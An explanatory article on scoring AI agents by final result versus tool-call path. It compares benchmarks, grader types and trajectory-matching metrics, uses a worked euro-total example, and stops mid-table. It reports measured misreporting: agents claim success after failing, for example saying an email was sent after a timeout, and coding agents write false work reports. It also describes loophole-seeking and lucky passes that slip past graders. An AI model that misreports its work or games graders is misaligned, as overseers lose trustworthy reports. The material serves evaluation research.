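# Scoring AI agents by their final result or by their path when several tool-call paths are valid

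## What is the difference between a correct result and a correct path?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools, such as a database or a booking system, over many steps. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The score can be based on the result, meaning the agent's answer or the change it made in a database. It can also be based on the path, meaning the sequence of tool calls that led to the result. Many tasks have several good solutions, so an unfamiliar path may still be correct. An agent can also reach the right result by guessing or by skipping a step that the task requires.

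Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software around the model a harness and points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

### What a run consists of

In a tool call, the agent sends a program a tool name and arguments, and the program carries out the request and returns a result or an error. Some calls only fetch information (reads) and others change something (writes). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and its retail shop has seven tools that write and eight that do not. For example, get_order_details is a read. return_delivered_order_items is a write that takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and changes the order's status in the shop's database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction between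 database queries and mutations. The distinction matters for grading because a grader can inspect the database afterwards to see what a write changed, but a read doesn't change the database.

A run, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory, or path, is the ordered record of its tool calls, their results and the messages. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), a collection of more than 31,000 agent runs, represents a trajectory as a list of steps, each written as a triple (h, a, r), where h is the text in which the agent plans, a is the action it takes and r is the feedback it receives. The outcome is what the run leaves at the end, which may be a final answer, a final state of the environment, or both. A grader scores some part of the trajectory or outcome. It may be a few lines of code that compare two databases, a person, or a second language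 model that reads the run and judges it.

A 19-step log in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, shows all of these parts. A user wants to move a team meeting by half an hour, add a new project lead to it, and email everyone an agenda. The agent reschedules the meeting, adds the participant and creates the agenda file. It asks for permission to send the email and gets it. It then calls send_email with three addresses, and the mail server returns the status "failed" with a connection timeout. The agent then tells the user that the email has gone out to all participants. *HINTBench* planted this fault, but agents often produce the same fault unprompted.

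### What the agent reports and what is true

A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying the flight is booked, even if it isn't. Under Anthropic's definition, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. The study covered 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, where a program checks the final state of the environment. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed that the job was done, for example that it had processed a refund when the records showed none. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, which is a crude method, but a manual check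 of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The rate of false claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani offers this check as a hypothesis to explain the difference, but the comparison rests on a single telecom domain with 15 false claims.

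Newer models still declare success on tasks they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot by writing code, and each agent declares success or failure before seeing a separate verifier's result. The agent running OpenAI's Astra declared success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two setups running Anthropic's Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs.

An agent can complete a task correctly and still make a false statement in its report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Some of these accompanied genuine edits and passing checks. Because the accuracy of a report is separate from the quality of the work, a grader that treats the report as evidence of the work will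 pass runs that it should fail.

When the task is to answer a question, the result is the answer itself, and the grader has to compare it with the true answer. Many customer-service tasks involve both answering questions and changing records. In τ-bench, a run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

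Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task at one attempt and fail it at the next. For this reason benchmark designers usually run each task several times. The simplest summary is the success rate, the share of runs that succeed. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, list it among the common measures of task completion, along with two others that take repetition into account:

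- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Three runs will all fail with probability 0.25³, or about 2%, so pass@3 is about 98%. All three will succeed with probability 0.75³, so pass^3 is about 42%.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, and evaluators estimate both measures from n recorded runs of a task, c of which succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Then

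pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Of all possible groups of k runs, the first formula gives the share with at least one success, and the second gives the share with only successes. Evaluators then average over tasks. Two agents with the same 75% success rate can have different average pass^3 scores. An agent that always solves three tasks in four and never solves the fourth has a pass^3 of 75%, while an agent that solves every task three times in four has a pass^3 of 42%.

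Pass@k comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from earlier work and supplied the estimator above. The measure suits settings where a programmer can generate many candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the agent has to be right every time. Their best agent in 2024, running GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

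Later models score higher, but a gap remains between passing a task at least once and passing it every time. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times on each of 229 office and household tasks. The model passed 76.4% of them at least once and 46.7% all three times. A pass in *ClawTrack* requires an adequate path as well as an adequate result, so these figures are not comparable with those from τ-bench. Both measures count passes, so someone must first decide what counts as a pass.

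### Four runs of one small task

Suppose a shop asks its agent for the total, in euros, of a customer's two open orders. The orders are for $40 and $60, and the exchange rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar. The correct answer is 100 × 0.90 = €90.

The task comes with one recorded correct solution, the reference path, which has five tool calls. First, find_customer identifies the customer, and list_orders returns the numbers of the two open orders. Two get_order calls then return $40 and $60, and get_exchange_rate returns 0.90. All five calls only read data. The database is the same after any run, so the outcome here is only the final answer.

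| Run | Tool calls | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | find_customer, list_orders, get_order, get_order, get_exchange_rate | €90 |
| Alternative run | search_open_orders, get_exchange_rate | €90 |
| Guessing run | find_customer, list_orders, get_order, get_order | €90 |
| Arithmetic-error run | find_customer, list_orders, get_order, get_order, get_exchange_rate | €80 |

In the alternative run, the agent uses a search tool that returns both amounts at once, so it needs only two calls. In the guessing run, the agent assumes an exchange rate of 0.90 without looking it up, and the guess happens to be right. In the arithmetic-error run, the agent looks up everything correctly and then miscalculates.

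For this task, a path is sound if its calls fetched the two amounts and the rate, which are all the facts the answer depends on. Any sequence of calls that does this is a valid path, even if the task's author didn't think of it. This gives the following table.

| | Sound path | Unsound path |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | Reference run, alternative run | Guessing run |
| **Wrong result** | Arithmetic-error run | (none of the four) |

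A run that skipped the last lookup and assumed a rate of 0.80 would fill the empty cell. It would answer €80, like the arithmetic-error run, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell that one agent needs to calculate better and the other needs to look things up.

Repeating the test may not expose the guess. Benchmark designers often freeze the data behind their tools so that every run starts from the same point, as Wu and colleagues do. If the rate in the test is always 0.90 and the agent always guesses 0.90, every run ends in €90 and pass^k is 100% for any k. The guess causes an error only when the rate changes. At 0.92, the correct total is €92, but the agent still answers €90.

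All four cells occur in real tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, give each run one verdict for its outcome and another for its process, in customer-service tasks that fall under legal rules. In one of their examples two agents file the same bank dispute and leave identical records, but only one of them tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as US rules require in that case. Their published rates for one model, gpt-5.4, translate into these counts over 120 runs:

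| gpt-5.4, 120 runs | Process passes | Process fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome passes** | 25 | 52 |
| **Outcome fails** | 1 | 42 |

Across all seven models and 840 runs, 582 runs passed on outcome, but 466 of those (80%) failed on process. Part of each process verdict came from a language model, whose verdicts matched a human expert's 88% of the time on 120 runs used to develop it.

Other benchmarks report a far lower share of correct results with bad paths. Liu and colleagues found process faults, such as ignored errors or changes made before the agent had cleared up an ambiguity, in 2,904 of 31,135 passing runs (9.3%). *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 122 of 1,136 passing coding runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". It separates these from runs that follow an unconventional but valid path, which correspond to the alternative run. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16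 systems answer audit questions from hospital records. When they stopped crediting correct verdicts that rested on a prohibited shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system.

Most of the gap between 10% and 80% probably comes from differences in what each team counts as a bad path. *CXBench* fails a run for a missing legal notice even if every lookup was correct. *ClawTrack* includes a "lucky pass" in which the agent made irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the answer. By the standard of the euro task, wasted calls do not make a path unsound as long as the agent fetched the facts it used.

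Only one of the 120 gpt-5.4 runs fell in the lower left cell, a sound path with a wrong result. Liu and colleagues also separate failure from fault, because a failed task may show no meaningful fault in the process. The number of runs in this cell depends on where the path is taken to end. The arithmetic-error run made the same tool calls as the reference run, but its path would also be unsound if the final calculation counted as a step.

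A grader produces a false positive when it passes a bad run and a false negative when it fails a good one. The reference run and the alternative run have a clear claim to pass, and the arithmetic-error run gave the customer a wrong figure, however careful its lookups were. The guessing run is harder to judge. A customer who wanted only the number has the right one, but a shop that plans to use the same agent next week at another rate can't rely on it to guess correctly again. A check of the answer alone cannot separate the guess from the two sound runs, and a check against the five recorded calls may reject the alternative run. The remaining questions are which of these runs should pass and which score can tell them apart.

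## How is a final result checked without prescribing the path?

An outcome check compares the final result of a run with what the task required and does not score the steps in between. Benchmarks differ in what they check. A table in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, lists τ-bench under final states, the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench under tests, and older tool-use benchmarks such as API-Bank under traces, meaning the tool calls themselves. Every outcome check leaves some differences between paths unscored and depends on an assumption about what a correct result looks like.

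### Matching a short answer

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored one, regardless of which tool calls the agent made. For questions with one correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, Anthropic considers an exact match good enough. In the euro task, only the run with the arithmetic error fails this check.

The designer has to know the right answer and recognise it in whatever form the agent writes it, such as "€90", "90.00 EUR" or "ninety euros". Designers can strip the formatting before comparing, allow a margin around numbers, or search for the stored answer anywhere in the message. But a looser match can accept wrong answers. A search for "90" also passes "€190" and "somewhere between €80 and €90". The stored answer must also stay correct, which is one reason to freeze the exchange rate.

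### Comparing the final database with a goal state

In τ-bench, the author of each task writes down a sequence of writes that solves it. After the run, the grader takes a fresh copy of the starting database, applies the recorded writes to it, and compares the result with the database that the agent left. Write s₀ for the starting database, w₁ to wₘ for the recorded writes and a₁ to aₙ for the agent's calls. Then

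goal state g = wₘ(… w₂(w₁(s₀)))

final state s = aₙ(… a₂(a₁(s₀)))

and the run passes the database check if s = g. The program compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole database, so a difference in a single field is enough to fail a run.

Reads and failed calls that changed nothing don't affect this comparison. The sequence of writes matters only if it changes the end state. For example, cancelling order A and then order B usually leaves the same records as cancelling B first. The reference path is used only to produce the target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds new tasks for this kind of benchmark, concludes that many trajectories may be correct as long as they lead to that state.

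The comparison also fails runs that make forbidden changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example in which an airline agent politely cancels a reservation in violation of the airline's policy. The run fails because the reservation is still active in the goal state.

For a task that only reads data, however, the database check only confirms that the database is unchanged. In the euro task, g equals s₀, so all four runs pass, as would a run in which the agent did nothing. τ-bench's second check, on the facts in the agent's messages, covers such tasks. But according to *A Matter of TASTE*, most tasks leave the checks on messages and actions out of the main score.

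*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the database and message checks and added three more. Each task uses a selection of the five.

- A status assertion is a small function that tests one condition in the final state, for example whether the customer's phone service is connected.
- A language assertion is a sentence that must be true of the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".
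- Action matching requires every call in the recorded solution to appear somewhere in the run.

Action matching checks the path. It would fail the alternative run in the euro task because that run contains only one of the five recorded calls.

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench, in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection, are scored only by status assertions. The designers used a program to build these tasks from small faults, each with a function that causes it, the calls that repair it, and an assertion that tests the repair. Each task combines several faults, and the program checks that the task remains unsolved until every repair has been applied. This method produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. An assertion passes in any end state where its condition holds, so the designers do not have to specify a single correct final database. But it tests only that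 condition, so a run that restored the connection and also changed an unrelated setting could still pass.

Full comparison requires each task to have exactly one correct end state. Barres and colleagues explain that the original τ-bench relied on carefully written customer instructions to ensure a single solution, but the instructions often failed to do so. *SABER* (2025), a study of agents' errors that re-audited the benchmark, found retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" while several cards are on file. An agent could reasonably charge any of them, but only one choice reproduces the goal state. The study also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and the researchers released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified.

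Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on shared benchmarks, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and keeps the other 26 in a cleaned set. The problems include wrong passenger details in the answer key and reference solutions that cancel flights that the policy doesn't allow to be cancelled. Small score differences between agents on the original airline set therefore mean very little.

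### Looking for unwanted changes

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps such as payment and music apps, uses tests written for each task instead of one comparison of the whole database. The tests check that the requested change happened (the postcondition) and that nothing else changed (the frame condition).

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes how tests check the final result of a task in which the agent must send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, that existing requests are intact, and that each new request matches the share its recipient owes. The agent can find out who owes what in any way and send the requests in any order.

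However, no test counts the new requests. The correct run sends three. If the agent sends one of them twice, the tests match both copies to the same coworker and the run passes, even though that coworker has been asked twice for the same money.

Abrich found this gap by deliberately damaging correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks, built from 16 templates with three variants each. Repeating the last write of each correct run added no counted change to the database in 33 tasks. In the other 15, the repeat did add a counted change, and the tests rejected 9 of these runs but passed 6, all from two templates. Adding one line per template to require the right number of new records made the tests reject all six bad runs and still pass the six correct ones. The original tests rejected all 168 runs with a required change removed or a wrong value.

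Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests' source code, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. Real agents do repeat writes, and in 29 of 249 published runs from 2024 that created a payment request, the agent repeated the same request. All 29 runs failed anyway, so none of them passed because of the gap.

WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on office forms, had a related fault. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that the task did not mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

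Comparing the whole database, as τ-bench does, would have caught the duplicates. But Abrich notes that some fields, such as timestamps, vary for harmless reasons, and that some tasks have several valid end states. A full comparison will therefore fail some good runs, though testing only selected conditions will pass some bad ones.

### Comparing states and tool results after each turn

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, is a widely used ranking of how well models call tools, introduced in a paper by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). Its multi-turn part runs conversations against eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the source code of a 2026 version to establish exactly what it checks. After each message from the user, the program executes the agent's calls on one copy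 of the services and the reference calls on another. The agent passes the turn if two conditions hold:

1. The public data of every service are the same in both copies.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the results that the agent's calls have returned so far, in any order.

The second condition covers reads and also ties the score to the tools that the reference path used. In the euro task, the alternative run fails because it gets both amounts in a single result, which matches none of the recorded results. The arithmetic-error run passes because it makes exactly the recorded calls, and neither condition checks the final figure the agent gives the customer.

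| Run | Answer match | Database comparison alone | BFCL's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | pass | pass | pass |
| Alternative run | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Guessing run | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| Arithmetic-error run | fail | **pass** | pass |

The verdicts in bold are hard to defend, though the one on the guessing run is disputed. Of the three checks, only BFCL's conditions catch the guess, but they also reject a sound shortcut and pass a wrong total. A designer could add an answer match to those conditions to fail the arithmetic-error run, but the alternative run would still fail.

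Within these limits, BFCL leaves the agent considerable freedom. Its designers have disabled the code's check on the order of calls. BFCL also does not penalize extra calls as long as they do not alter the final state. Across 11 open models, Kovalenko and Redchych found that steps beyond those in the reference used between 2% and 28% of all input tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The comparison also skips data marked as private, such as the agent's current folder, so an agent that moves to the wrong folder is not penalized unless a later call exposes the mistake.

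BFCL is stricter about questions because the user's messages are a fixed script, so nobody answers an agent that asks for permission. If the agent asks and waits when the reference path calls a tool, it has made no call and fails the turn. In 322 of the basic set's 734 turns, the reference path deletes something, sends a message, spends money or does something similarly hard to undo without first asking the user, so a careful agent that stopped to ask would fail. Some turns in other sets reward asking for missing information, but no turn in any set rewards asking for permission.

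### Running hidden tests

Coding benchmarks can run the code an agent writes. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported problem from a public Python project, then runs the project's tests, which the agent has not seen. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. The requirement not to break passing tests is a frame condition, like the one in AppWorld, but it covers only behavior that the tests check. The agent can edit any files in any order and choose any design, as long as the program passes the tests.

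Tests can also use inputs the agent never saw. Suppose the shop had asked for a program to calculate euro totals, rather than for one total. A hidden test at a second exchange rate would expose a program with the rate 0.90 hard-coded, but repeated runs at a frozen rate would not.

Fair tests must require what the task description states and nothing else. Anthropic warns of a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can fail even if it does what the task asked. Anthropic also cites tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which told agents to reach a certain score although the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Tests can also be too weak. Abrich lists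 several studies that found incorrect programs among the solutions that passed.

### Counting the facts in an answer

A market survey or a literature review has no single correct wording. Here the designer can list the facts that a good answer must contain and compute

coverage = listed facts found in the answer / all listed facts

A benchmark may report this share directly or set a minimum for passing. MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on large collections of tools, grades answers by how much of a list of claims they cover and uses a language model to decide which claims are present.

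Coverage doesn't measure the wording or order of the answer, or where the agent got its facts. It is valid only if every listed fact is necessary and the list is complete. For the euro task, a list might hold three facts: the customer has two open orders, they come to $100, and the total is €90. An agent that replies only "€90" scores one third, although the customer asked for nothing more. An agent that reports the two orders and the $100 but gives a total of €80 scores two thirds. The guessing run scores 100% if it states all three facts.

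A plain count also deducts nothing for false statements the agent adds. Anthropic suggests combining it with a groundedness check, which tests whether the sources the agent retrieved support its claims. That check would catch an invented exchange rate, but it requires the record of the run.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

The most direct evidence on scoring errors comes from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four benchmarks. Three experts read the complete records of 496 runs, one per task, including the tool calls, environment changes and final response. They decided whether each run had succeeded and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts differed from the official ones in 92 cases. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

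| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | database comparison and assertions | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | share of claims covered, judged by a language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | comparison of calls and states | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

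LiveMCPBench, like MCP-Atlas, tests agents on large sets of tools. Its LLM judge receives the trajectory as well as the final response, so the benchmark's 30.5% figure is not an error rate for pure outcome checks. The two benchmarks that grade mainly by program, BFCL and τ²-bench, together had 51 disagreements in 312 tasks, or 16%.

Of the 11 disagreements in τ²-bench, eight were false negatives and three were false positives. Correcting them would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points. The errors in BFCL are harder to interpret. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the agent failed 25, and in 20 of those the program reported a mismatch between states. Some were real failures, in which the agent left out a required action. Others came from a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

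In Task 7, one of the false negatives in τ²-bench, a customer with several flight reservations wants to cancel two of them and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls, and the final database matches the goal state. The run fails because the message check searches for the text "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. Allowing for commas or currency signs would not have helped, because the stored answer was wrong.

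In Task 10, one of the false positives, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent never calls the return tool and hands the conversation to a human employee. It passes because the goal state for this task is the unchanged database and nothing else in the grading requires a return. As in the euro task, doing nothing satisfies the database check when the goal state equals the starting state. Earlier versions of τ-bench even passed empty responses on some tasks, according to a 2025 audit that Abrich cites.

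Task 10 is less clear-cut than it appears in the audit. If the shop's policy rules out the return, the database should stay unchanged, and a refusal or a transfer may be the correct response. The experts' labels depended on whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, so an agent that correctly refused a forbidden request would count as having failed.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This spread combines variation in the agent with variation in the grader. The agent took a new path each time, and the grader used a language model twice per task, first to write a fresh list of criteria and then to judge the run against them.

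Chance alone can account for most of the observed standard deviation of 5.4 points. If an agent had a 69.4% probability of passing each of 95 tasks, independently, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and somewhat lower if some tasks were easier than others. The randomness could have come from the agent or the judge. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to grade the same set of runs repeatedly. Whatever the source, a gap of three or four points between two agents that have each run this benchmark once is weak evidence that one is better.

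The audit also used only one agent per benchmark, Kimi K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 for the other three, so the rates may partly reflect how those agents behave, and they cannot show whether grading errors favour some agents over others. The paper also introduces its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and reports that its verdicts agreed with experts in 95.5% of 420 cases. As the paper acknowledges, those cases come from different tasks and mostly different models, so the figure does not show that Tool-Veritas would have graded the audited tasks better. Task 7 is about flights, but the audit presents it as an example from the retail part of τ²-bench, which covers shop orders. The arithmetic in the example still holds, but the label raises doubt about which tasks make up the 112.

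Dong and colleagues (2026), whose results Abrich reports, found a similar problem. They checked 150 failure verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks, and 15.3% were wrong. They did not check the passes. An error rate of roughly one verdict in six or seven is plausible for benchmarks of this generation, but the rate varies so much between benchmarks that this figure is a poor guide to any particular one.

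### Two results for Claude Opus 4.5

Grading errors become more visible as agents improve. Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, supplied two well-documented cases.

In a τ²-bench task, an airline customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids such changes, and the benchmark requires the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead proposed upgrading the customer to another cabin and then changing the flight. This costs more, but the written policy allows both steps, since all passengers can change cabin and those outside basic economy can change flights. The run counted as a failure because the benchmark's designers had not anticipated this solution.

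Anthropic's announcement calls the solution legitimate and insightful. The company's technical report on the model, in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, instead describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole. It adds that the model stopped once the policy stated that its intent was to prevent any route to a modification. Whether the original verdict was a false negative depends on whether the agent should be judged by the policy's wording or by its purpose. The policy as written permitted the upgrade and the change, so failing the agent seems unfair, but the failure would be justified if the airline meant to sell tickets that nobody could change. The grader could accept only one of these two defensible end states.

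In the second case, CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data of a scientific paper, reruns the analysis and answers questions about the results. Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, which Anthropic attributes to corrected grading and a less restrictive harness. In Anthropic's example, a grader had rejected "96.12" because the stored value was "96.124991…".

The benchmark's own team separated the effects of the harness and the grading in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Moving the model from the team's standard harness to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grading. Correcting the grades of eight tasks and removing one that could no longer be reproduced because its dataset had gone offline raised it to 95%. The harness therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain and grading for one third. The official leaderboard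 for *CORE-Bench Hard* shows both the automatic score and the corrected one. The team does not know why the harness mattered so much, and the older Opus 4.1 scored about ten points lower under Claude Code than under the standard harness.

The fault with decimals came from a sensible precaution. The designers had run each analysis three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three results with mean m and standard deviation d, the usual formula gives

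m ± 4.97 × d

If the analysis involves randomness, d is positive and the interval leaves room for rounding. If the analysis gives the same number each time, d is zero and the interval is a single point, so even a rounding difference fails the check. In other tasks, the agent used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the designers had in mind, and the automatic grader marked its answer wrong.

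When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, so a few faulty tasks were hard to notice among the many real failures. When an agent scored 78%, only 22 points of failure remained, and correcting the benchmark removed 17 of them, so more than three quarters of that agent's apparent failures were faults in the benchmark.

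## Why does comparing a run with one reference path fail?

An answer check misses the guess in the euro task. Comparing the agent's tool calls with the reference path can catch it, because that path looks up every fact the answer needs. Software for testing agents offers several such comparisons, some that require identical calls and others that count the calls the two paths share. All of them use one recorded solution as the standard, so an agent that solves the task another way scores lower.

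### Where other valid paths come from

A task can have several valid paths for at least six reasons:

- **Independent calls can come in any order.** In the euro task, the agent can look up the exchange rate before or after the orders. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) uses a test set of queries whose correct paths differ only in the sequence of calls.
- **Different tools can do the same job.** A shop may have one tool that finds customers by email address and another that finds them by name and postcode.
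- **Different arguments can have the same effect.** Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, a system that builds practice tasks for agents, give the example of a "limit" parameter. If a customer has two open orders, a search capped at 10 results and one capped at 20 return the same list.
- **One broad call can replace several narrow ones.** The alternative run gets both amounts from search_open_orders.
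- **Extra reads do no harm.** An agent may check an order's delivery date without needing it.
- **Agents recover from errors.** An agent that mistypes an order number, reads the error message and tries again makes one more call than the reference path.

Changing the order of two steps can also change their arguments. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, includes the problem of finding the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with 3.4-foot sides. The reference path squares 3.4 to get 11.56, divides by 2, divides by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet. An agent that divides by π first and then by 2 gets the same radius. But neither of its divisions matches the reference path, because it divides 11.56 by π and then 3.68 by 2, while the reference path divides 11.56 by 2 and then 5.78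 by π.

The recorded path may also contain a mistake. *TOUMAII* (2026) is a training set of 4.5 million pairs, each with a preferred tool call and a rejected one. The preferred calls come from recorded runs, and some may be errors that the agent corrected a step later. The paper warns that some rejected calls may be valid.

### How fast the paths multiply

An agent can make three independent lookups in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. If two tools would serve for each lookup, there are also 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose the tools, which makes 48 valid paths. In general, n independent lookups with m usable tools each allow

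n! × mⁿ paths

For five lookups with two tools each, that is 3,840. Extra reads and retries add more, without any fixed limit.

Most tasks allow fewer sequences than this, because some calls depend on the results of others. In the euro task, the agent has to find the customer before it can list the orders, and list the orders before it can open them. It can open the two orders in either sequence and look up the rate at any of five points, so the five recorded calls have 2 × 5 = 10 valid sequences. A grader that requires the recorded sequence accepts only one of the ten. In a task where every call depends on the previous call's result, only one sequence is valid.

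### How the matching scores work

Write r₁ to rₘ for the calls in the reference path R, and a₁ to aₙ for the agent's calls A. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for Google's evaluation service on Vertex AI, defines five scores that compare them:

exact match = 1 if A and R are identical, otherwise 0

in-order match = 1 if A contains all of R in the recorded order, otherwise 0

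any-order match = 1 if A contains all of R in any order, otherwise 0

precision = number of calls in A that also appear in R / n

recall = number of calls in R that also appear in A / m

In-order and any-order match both allow extra calls. Precision falls when the agent makes calls that are not in the reference path, and recall falls when it omits calls that are. Repeating a call from the reference path does not lower precision under this definition, so an agent that looked up the exchange rate three times would still have a precision of 1.

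LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four modes for comparing a run with a reference path in its AgentEvals package. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* lists them as strict, unordered, superset (at least the calls in the reference path) and subset (only calls in the reference path). The following table shows which departures from the reference path each mode allows.

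| Option | Different order | Extra calls | Missing calls | Substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google exact match | no | no | no | no |
| Google in-order match | no | yes | no | no |
| Google any-order match | yes | yes | no | no |
| LangChain strict | no | no | no | no |
| LangChain unordered | yes | no | no | no |
| LangChain superset | yes | yes | no | no |
| LangChain subset | yes | no | yes | no |

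Google's any-order match allows extra calls, but LangChain's similarly named unordered mode does not. According to LangChain's *Agent Evals*, the strict mode also compares the structure of the messages, though not their wording. An agent that requests both orders in one message could therefore fail if the reference path requests them in separate messages.

By default, LangChain counts two calls as matching only if they use the same tool and the same arguments, though developers can relax this rule. In one example from Google's sample data, the reference path turns off device 2 but the agent turns off device 3. Comparing only tool names would give the agent a perfect score. In another example, the agent reads the wrong user's preferences, then sets the living room to 23 degrees. Only the second of these two calls matches the reference path, so precision and recall are both 0.5, even though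 the room ends up at the reference temperature.

Pydantic's Python library includes a similar evaluator, with versions of precision and recall that take order into account. They count the calls in the longest series that appears in the same order in both the agent's path and the reference path. If the reference path is a, b, c and the agent calls a, x, b, that series is a, b, so precision and recall are both 2/3.

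### The scores of the four runs

The alternative run makes two calls, one of which (get_exchange_rate) is among the five in the reference path, so its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/5. The guessing run makes four of the five reference calls and no others, so its precision is 4/4 and its recall is 4/5.

| Run | Exact match | In-order match | Any-order match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
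| Reference run (€90) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative run (€90) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Guessing run (€90) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic-error run (€80) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The run with the wrong answer ties for first on every score. As with BFCL's conditions, adding an answer match would correct that, but the guess would still score higher than the sound alternative on both precision and recall. Any pass mark low enough to admit the alternative would therefore also admit the guess.

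The guessing run scores well because these formulas give every recorded call the same weight. It leaves out only one call, but that call supplies a fact the answer depends on. The alternative run leaves out four calls but loses no information, because its search returns the same amounts.

### What looser matching fixes

Looser matching does help when a run reorders calls or adds extra ones. Three more runs of the euro task show how much it helps. Each run makes all five recorded calls and answers €90.

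| Run | Exact match | In-order match | Any-order match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
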